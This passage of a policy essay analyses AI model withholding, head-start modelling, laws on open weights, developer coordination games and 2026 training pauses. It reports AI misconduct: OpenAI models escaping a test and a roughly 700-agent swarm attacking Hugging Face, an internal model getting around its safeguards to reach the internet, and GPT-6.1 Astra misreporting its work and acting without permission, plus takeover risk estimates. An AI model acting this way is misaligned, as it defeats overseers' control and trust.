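Commey's starting value for *λ* is 0.95, which means attackers need about a year on average. If defenders need three months on average, *μ* is 4. A three-month head start then gives 4/4.95 × (1 − e^(−1.24)), or 57%, and six months gives 74%.

| Defenders' average time | Two-week head start | Three months | Six months | One year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
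| 3 months (*μ* = 4) | 14% | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| About 5 months (*μ* = 2.5) | 9% | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 12 months (*μ* = 1) | 4% | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |

The top row is optimistic because it uses a rate of 4, the fastest in the main set of tests, while Commey's starting value is 2.5. A two-week head start, like Z.AI's, achieves little in any row. Defenders that need a year have only a 44% chance with a year's head start, while those that need three months have a 57% chance with a three-month head start. A developer may therefore do more good by helping its partners work faster, for example by paying for engineers to test patches, than by making everyone else wait longer.

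Attackers may also be quicker than Commey assumes. If they can use the first release from any of the five rivals in the earlier example, *λ* is 2.5. With a six-month head start, the fastest defenders' chance then falls from 74% to 59%, and no head start can raise it above 62%.

The formula assumes that the two sides work independently and at constant rates, and that the developer keeps to its announced date. It also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, that nothing leaks from the chosen defenders, and that finished repairs work. Finally, it treats all the defenders as a single project that either finishes or doesn't, although real organisations will finish at different times. If each had the same 74% chance of finishing before the head start ended, about a quarter of them would on average still be exposed at that point.

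Commey also considers the defenders who get no early access, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software. Under the starting values, they need about 17 months to find a substitute for a withheld model, while well-resourced attackers need about 13. Withholding would then delay these defenders, whom it is meant to protect, about four months longer than the attackers.

This is partly an argument for immediate release. After a year of withholding, 61% of the well-resourced attackers and 50% of the defenders would have found a substitute. Releasing the model at the start would therefore help the defenders more, because 50% of them would otherwise still have no substitute after a year, compared with 39% of the attackers.

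But the comparison leaves out attackers with few resources, who have almost no way of getting a substitute. Releasing the model would give it to nearly all of them. The comparison also assumes that the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from the model's release, because it is five times as useful to them. Published weights are also permanent, so any harm they cause may continue long after defenders have caught up.

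Faster attackers therefore weaken the case for withholding, but their speed alone does not decide it. Commey compared four policies (permanent restriction, a head start followed by release, and immediate release with or without safeguards) under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in 25% of the combinations where attackers found substitutes slowly and in 13% of those where they found them quickly. The amount of casual misuse mattered more, with permanent restriction best in 3% of combinations at the lowest level and 38% at the highest. These shares are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Permanent restriction was best in 32% of all combinations with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones.

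Withholding a model can keep the capability from casual criminals even when a government already has its own model. Withholding is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough crime to make up for the help that defenders lose.

Nobody has measured the rates that would settle such a case. Open models trail in cybersecurity by four to seven months, but that is the time between two releases, not how long a particular gang needs to get a model working or a hospital needs to install a patch. Commey suggests that developers record these times and end a head start when their partners have tested and installed the important patches, rather than on a fixed date.

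Outsiders would need to see such records too. Restricting a model also protects the developer's subscription income, so a company may prefer to keep it restricted even when defenders gain nothing from the delay. Unless the company can show what defenders repaired, outsiders can't tell whether it gave them a head start or just gave its best customers privileged access.

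## Legal minimum standards and open weights (2024–2026)

Developers that restricted dangerous models in 2026 delayed the release of comparable ones by only months, because any rival that disagreed with the restrictions was free to release its own. A law could remove that freedom by setting a *minimum standard* that every covered developer must meet. But it would raise the effective threshold only if it bound the least cautious developer able to release such a model.

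### A strict limit that misses one developer

In a hypothetical case, five developers accept a 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10% risk of serious harm, respectively. The first four can build comparable systems today, and the 10% developer is six months behind. A government forbids the release of any system with more than a 2% chance of serious harm, but the 10% developer works abroad and ignores the law.

| Chance of serious harm | No law | 2% limit that misses the 10% developer | 2% limit that binds all five |
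|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Released now | Released now | Released now |
| 4% | Released now | Released in six months | Not released |
| 8% | Released in six months | Released in six months | Not released |
| 12% | Not released | Not released | Not released |

The law that misses one developer affects only the system with a 4% risk, delaying its release to the public by six months. Without the law, the developer with a 5% threshold would have released it at once. Once the developer with a 10% threshold has caught up, the effective threshold is 10%, the same as it would have been without the law.

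A stricter limit, such as 1%, wouldn't help, because it would also delay the 1.5% system and the 8% system would still come out in six months. A 5% limit that bound everyone would do more, because nobody could release the 8% system.

A law that binds four out of five developers is more useful against harms that grow with each deployment, since it protects the four developers' customers unless they switch to the fifth.

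Actual laws rarely contain a number like 2%, so their effect on the threshold is harder to see. That effect depends on which developers a law covers, what triggers it, whether it applies to downloadable weights, and whether it lets anyone stop a release or only punish the developer afterwards.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including by direct download, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Open models are exempt from some documentation requirements, but only below that threshold.

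Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can do this with a hosted service, but once it has published the weights, it can do little more than take down its own download page.

The Act doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide completed in July 2025. Its signatories promise to release a model only if they find the systemic risks acceptable, but they write their own criteria. A 10% developer could sign the Code and keep its 10% bar unless the Commission objected. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and so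 concentrates on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French open-weight developer Mistral were among the first signatories. Meta refused, and the first list included no Chinese developer. The Act still applies to companies that didn't sign, but the Commission has to find out for itself what they are doing.

### California and New York

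In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation but can't block a release.

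SB 53 therefore makes a developer's own policy enforceable without changing what the policy permits. That could help in a race, because a company with a published 3% bar can't quietly change it to 5%. But a company that publishes a 10% bar complies by keeping to it, and one whose framework has a conditional clause may use that clause. A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

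New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

The 10²⁶ trigger can also miss efficient developers. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its R1, with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the trigger. Developers have since trained much larger open models, but a model trained on a rival's outputs still needs less computing to reach the same ability.

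### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the closest to a licence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill text on Congress.wiki defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing its weights.

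Compliance, however, only requires developers to take part in the tests and hand over what the government asks for. The bill would stop developers from releasing a model if they refused testing, but not if the model tested badly. It would also have the government draw up plans for permanent oversight, which could include a real licence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create a federal version of the state laws and add outside assessment. The bill is unusually clear about open weights. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, and releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

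The bill's financial thresholds could exclude the developers that matter most. A company must publish a risk framework only if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending need assessment by a federally licensed outside body. A laboratory that spent $12 billion but gave its models away and earned $40 million would avoid both requirements. The government could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to cheaper models if they developed dangerous capabilities.

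Under the standard, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A system with an 8% chance of serious harm could pass if the assessor thought its benefits were large enough.

If developers could choose among several assessors, the unilateralist's curse would apply to assessors too. A developer that could try five independent assessors, each with a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful system, would have the same 58% chance as before of finding one that approved. The bill would let the government revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. This should discourage leniency, but revocation would mostly come after the models had been released.

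The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't use this exception by pointing to a rival's open model. SB 53 has the same wording. This restriction could slow the gradual loosening of standards that marginal-risk tests create. However, another part of the bill's definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that anything a downloadable model provides is public. Congress could prevent this by repeating the words about foundation models there.

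Other bills deal with testing or emergencies. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to powerful models before release, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that developers would not need approval to release them or have to fix problems found in testing. The act would, however, define a frontier model by its capabilities rather than the computing power used to build it, so it could cover a developer who builds a powerful model with less computing power.

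The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, points out that open models can't have such a switch and that the bill doesn't cover them. He puts its maximum fine at around $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, and thinks a company could well afford that if the alternative was to stop serving its model. Daily fines are designed for services that a company can switch off, and a developer that has published its weights can't end the violation by switching off its own service.

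A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September would go furthest. Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress passed the override but weakened the power to block, the legal minimum could end up lower than it is now.

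None of these bills was close to passing in mid-September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote, but that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that there would be no action before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump had just dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax.

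### Control without a licensing law

In June 2026, however, a US Commerce Department directive under the export control rules forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline temporarily. The Center for American Progress called the resulting system "de facto licensing" and objected that Congress had never explicitly authorised it.

The White House then completed its voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The administration has kept the text secret, so *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it from press reports. The framework covers only closed models that reach classified benchmarks for hacking, and their developers would give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Open models, including Chinese ones, are exempt however capable they are.

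In the five-developer example, this is like restricting the 1% and 2% developers and exempting the 10% one. It can still help, because closed models usually reach a new ability first, which gives the government time to prepare. But the benefit ends when a comparable open model appears. An open model matched parts of Mythos 5's hacking ability within about two months.

### China's rules

A Chinese minimum standard might do more than a stricter American one, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models. Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models but mainly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on testing for unexpected abilities. The measures also govern services offered to the public inside China, and it isn't clear that a laboratory provides such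 a service when it posts weights for foreigners to download.

China's government has been paying more attention to dangerous capabilities. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of open models, but it is non-binding guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger oversight of AI risks but sets no test that models must pass before release. Policies such as DeepSeek's are therefore mostly voluntary for now.

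| Measure | Who is covered | Trigger | Applies to downloadable weights? | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone placing a model on the EU market | 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties | Yes | Can order withdrawal, and fine |
| SB 53 (California) | Mainly developers earning over $500 million a year | 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Fines only |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Fines only |
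| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers of advanced systems | 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Blocks developers that refuse testing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above revenue and spending thresholds | 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Outside assessment, emergency shutdown |
| White House framework | Developers that agree to take part | Classified hacking benchmarks | No | None formally |
| Interim Measures (China) | Services to the public in China | Offering a service | Partly | Can suspend a service |

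### Reaching developers abroad

A government can pressure a foreign developer to follow its laws by controlling access to its market. But the developer can choose to leave that market, and people there can still download its open weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, yet Italians could still download the model from other sites. Licence terms are no better a barrier. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

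In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Such a ban could reduce the Chinese developers' income, and perhaps their ability to train the next model, but it wouldn't affect a criminal who downloads the current one.

Chip controls work earlier, by making it harder to train a dangerous model. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that China makes too few advanced chips to overtake the United States without American ones, and called for a crackdown on smuggling. He conceded that distillation partly gets around chip controls because it needs far less computing power than training from scratch. In August six senators introduced the BLADE Act to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the technology of closed American models. If both measures worked, they would put the 10% developer further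 behind without making its deployment threshold stricter.

Hosting sites are another point of control. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. It is subject to American law, so a court could order it to remove a model, but that would stop only casual users.

Modified copies make removal even harder. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reported over 38,000 shared derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A site would have to work out which of these derivatives kept the dangerous ability.

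Cloud companies may be a better place to enforce rules on the largest models, because most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 will have to rent the chips. A government could require cloud companies to identify those customers or refuse to run certain models. These rules would not affect small models that run on a home computer or customers of clouds in other countries, and governments cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

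### The open letter of July 2026

The possible ban on Chinese models set off a public dispute about open weights. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The others included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google joined within days, and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

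The signatories argued that open models let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban. They wrote that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can examine an open model and help fix it. They asked the government to fund computing and shared training resources and to avoid "premature restrictions".

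Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear was an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, which he noted might be trained in secret and never published. His second fear was misuse and misalignment, which he thought open weights might make worse. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither fear, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

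Besides action on chips and distillation, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that the tests should determine whether open models are riskier, and that this should not be decided in advance. His wider proposals on legislation cover what should follow a failed test.

Amodei recognised that testing would have to be global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought this possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. That cooperation may be difficult to obtain while denying China chips, and without it his tests would bind only four of the five developers.

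Both sides have money at stake, though that doesn't settle whether their arguments are right. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cheap open models increase demand for them. Mowshowitz thought many signatories simply wanted a free supply of something their own products depend on. Anthropic sells hosted access, so a free model of similar quality competes with it directly. OpenAI and Google also sell hosted access but signed anyway, which may mean only that they gave up nothing by signing.

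### Attackers, defenders and closed failures

The letter's best argument is that open weights help defenders, and the attack on Hugging Face in July supports it. The company needed an open model to analyse the break-in because hosted models refused to help. But developers of hosted models could solve that problem by giving verified defenders a version that refuses less, as Anthropic did with its partners in Project Glasswing. Open weights help every defender, including the volunteers whom such programmes overlook, but they also help every attacker.

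Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders, citing biology as his main example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Software makers, by contrast, can ship a patch in weeks. The argument that broad access helps defenders is therefore much stronger for hacking than for pathogens, and a single rule for both will be too strict for hacking or too lax for pathogens.

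The signatories also argued that closed models aren't inherently safe. In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia likewise said that the risks of misuse are not unique to open systems. The attackers at Hugging Face were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test. Lau and colleagues report that about 700 agents took part and that 95% of the activity came from a model OpenAI had withheld from the public. The incident is a good argument for regulating what developers do inside their own laboratories, but a weaker one for publishing weights, because OpenAI could deactivate the model afterwards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said it had done so permanently.

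Anyone can test an open model for hidden behaviour, which is difficult with a hosted service. But Mowshowitz objects, much as Seger and colleagues did in 2023, that the argument about outsiders finding and fixing faults fits open-source software better than model weights.

### How much evidence a restriction needs

In August 2025, AI Frontiers published a broader case against keeping open models behind the frontier. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5, and Meta had delayed its largest open model. According to the article, companies were forming an unspoken agreement to publish weaker models and sell access to their best ones. It argued that if frontier models become essential, everyone else will have to "rent their digital plows" from a few firms.

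Its author would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. On this view, safeguards also exist outside AI developers, since banks can block suspicious payments and laboratories that make DNA can screen their orders. Rules based on a developer's control over its model also favour closed companies, which can monitor users and cut them off, while an open developer may have no clear way to comply.

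That last complaint is fair, and lawmakers could meet it by judging open developers on what they can do before release, as the EU's Code mostly does. The demand for confident evidence is harder to accept for extreme harms, because the best evidence would be an actual attack, and by then the weights would be widely distributed. The article's claim that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage also no longer holds for hacking, as GLM-5.3's cheap attacks on Firefox showed.

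The two sides differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. If necessary, AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and record the reasons for their decision. This is close to the mandatory testing that Amodei wants. They disagree about who decides whether to release a model after a worrying result. If developers only have to explain their decision, they can still release the model, so the rule would inform the public without raising the effective threshold.

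### Accepting deaths now to reduce a later risk

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument for tolerating some dangerous open models in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He expects that publishing models that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause 100,000 deaths a year. At $1–10 million per life, those deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits would outweigh that cost.

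But Greenblatt worries more about later systems that could take over from humans, a risk he puts at roughly 30%. Open models could reduce that risk by letting outside researchers retrain models and study their internal workings, and by showing the public what AI can do. He estimates that AI takeover and other AI-related causes will kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation, or about 1.6 billion. On that estimate, open release would prevent more deaths than it caused if each year of it reduced those later deaths by one part in 16,000.

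The argument is fragile because, by the same arithmetic, the total harm from open release would double if it increased the later toll by one part in 16,000. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models might also speed up AI development by outsiders, and one reader replied that they would give countries such as North Korea nearly the best models available. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open release raises or lowers takeover risk, which nobody has measured.

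Another reader found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and thought they mostly worked with much smaller, less dangerous ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit without publishing their strongest models. Greenblatt expected researchers to move to larger models over time, but agreed that the benefit was uncertain and would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

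He also would not campaign for such releases, and he calls them "unilateral and aggressive" unless a legitimate and impartial third party has made the decision. He wants developers to remove virology data from training, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and he wants much better screening of DNA orders. He expects open release to become harmful once models can considerably speed up AI research, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. The swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face suggests that closed models, at least, have come closer to the second condition since he wrote.

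### Different rules for different models

Özcan and colleagues favoured tiered rules over a single rule for all open models. A developer could release a model openly if a rigorous assessment gave credible evidence that its risks were manageable, and would otherwise restrict access. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, the reverse of what AI Frontiers proposes.

One reason to regulate open-weight models in tiers is that they vary widely. Among the ten most downloaded text models in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but a rule strict enough for the largest models would be pointless for the smallest. Most businesses, students and researchers could keep using open models without noticing a tiered rule.

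AI Frontiers' criticism of existing rules also applies to tiers. Experts disagree about how to measure the risks, so the boundaries would be partly arbitrary, and developers just below one would have a strong incentive to stay there. Regulators could reduce this problem by basing tiers on tests of specific abilities instead of size or training cost. They would also need access to the models, because outsiders currently can't verify whether a developer follows its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues point out.

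A tiered rule still fails if the least cautious developer ignores it. But only a few companies can train a model that would reach the strictest tier, and most are in the United States or China, so those two governments could regulate nearly all of them.

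## Agreements among developers to wait or slow down (2024–2026)

Developers could also raise the effective deployment threshold by agreeing to hold back dangerous models or to build them more slowly. An agreement can include companies in any country, so it might cover a developer that ignores American and European law. But it works only if the least cautious developer joins and complies, and companies have no court of their own to punish a developer that doesn't.

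### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made the broadest promise so far by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, later renamed Z.AI. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which publish many of the strongest open models, did not sign at Seoul.

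Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

Each signatory to the commitments chose its own threshold, as developers do under California's SB 53. The commitments made these thresholds easier to see but did not set a minimum for all companies.

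Compliance has been partial. METR counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks at the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published in August 2025. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without details of its safety tests. Google replied that it had kept its promises, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. Some signatories have since adopted policies that let them loosen their safeguards if a competitor does, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks.

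### When waiting pays

Suppose two companies each have a system that is risky now but would be much safer after six more months of work. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 4. If both release now, each gets 2. If only one releases now, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each company would rather wait if the other does, so the only reason to release now is the fear that the other will.

If a company thinks the other will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* on average, and moving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Waiting is therefore better only when *p* is more than two thirds.

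The same condition applies with more rivals, except that *p* is now the chance that all of them wait, because a single early release removes the benefit. If their decisions are independent, the condition requires each rival to be more likely to wait as the group grows.

| Rivals | How likely each must be to wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 9 | 96% |

If a company has four rivals and each is 80% likely to wait, there is only a 41% chance that all four will. The average value of waiting is then 1.6, compared with 2.4 for going ahead. The company therefore goes ahead, although it would have preferred everyone to wait, and its rivals can reason the same way.

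Real companies watch one another, which helps. If the four rivals would either all wait or all move, a two-thirds chance that they wait is enough again. So being able to check what rivals are doing can be as valuable as goodwill.

If the payoff for moving alone is 5 instead of 3, trust is no longer enough to make companies wait. Even a company that is certain the others will wait gets 5 by moving and only 4 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by moving whatever the others do, so an agreement needs penalties. If a company that moves early loses an amount *f*, waiting is better when *f* is greater than 2 − *p*. The penalty must be above 1 for a company that fully trusts its rivals and above 2 for one that doesn't trust them at all. If only half of the companies that cheat are penalized, the penalty has to be twice as large.

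A company gains more by moving alone if its lead would last longer. With an ordinary product, a lead might bring a few months of extra sales. But if AI is doing much of the research on the next model, a small lead could keep growing. Companies now in the first game could therefore end up in the second, and an agreement based on trust alone would fail just as the stakes rose.

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Their answers were consistent with a game in which each company prefers to pause as long as all the others do. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing even if the others pause.

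### Calls for a slowdown

The July article followed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of the leading laboratories published after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to slow down deliberately.

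On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that two things had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because companies were using it to build better AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

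Amodei thought earlier proposals for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models show that behaviour, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
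- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would help with the problem in the waiting game, because a company that can see its rivals waiting has less reason to fear that they won't. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would let companies do this work without giving up commercial advantage, but this is true only if they all slow down.

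According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Altman had already raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Agreeing in public is easy, however, and the executives hadn't settled how much to slow down, for how long, or what would happen to a company that didn't slow down.

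### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed proposal. In the second part of his essay, Amodei asked for legislation based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outside bodies test frontier models, and the government can block their release, training or internal use.
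- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company has to give outside evaluators the access that Anthropic offered voluntarily.
- **A speed limit:** a company waits, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing the frontier:** companies have to meet set safety standards before they can train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability.

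The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening in or understanding the process. He compares the limit to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, according to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

The power to block a release affects the effective threshold most directly. A limit on self-improvement can give everyone more time, but a company could obey it and still release a model that others consider too dangerous.

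The other essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, and to loosen those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. They argue for limiting intelligence itself because even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

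Developers that agree on a shared limit need a common way to measure whether their models are within it. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Perplexity would be convenient, but a model that predicts text no better than its rivals might still be much better at hacking. If companies agreed only on an overall limit, their models could therefore differ widely in the capabilities that matter.

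The proposals also differ in how they would deal with cheating. Amodei's law would impose penalties, so it could work even if a company would profit most by going ahead while others wait. The agreement on standards that Altman and Brockman propose would need enforcement in that case, but it could be enough by itself if companies rush mainly because they fear one another.

### What the companies held back

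In 2026, companies delayed training new models and withheld finished ones from the public, and press reports often call both decisions pauses. A model whose training is delayed doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it, leak it or use it to build the next one. A developer that withholds a finished model can still use it.

| When | Developer | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Paused for two weeks, with the largest planned runs on hold for longer | Slowed the release of Astra |
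| September | OpenAI | Paused for its most powerful models | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the next generation until at least January | Paused the general release of new frontier models |

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding success, were still on hold, though smaller ones continued. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said the new security measures had come at "great cost". According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), the September pause came after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that this pause, which also covered evaluations, had hurt the company's competitive position.

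GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company applying its own standard to a finished model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but cancelled the release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue a task without asking permission. OpenAI planned to keep developing more capable models and make those safer instead. Misbehaviour of this kind also puts off customers, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that was dangerous only to other people.

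Anthropic was slower to act. In August, while OpenAI was delaying Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. The company planned to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

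Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve. This delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also began an experimental version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable, but it may use the model for safety research after a safety assessment.

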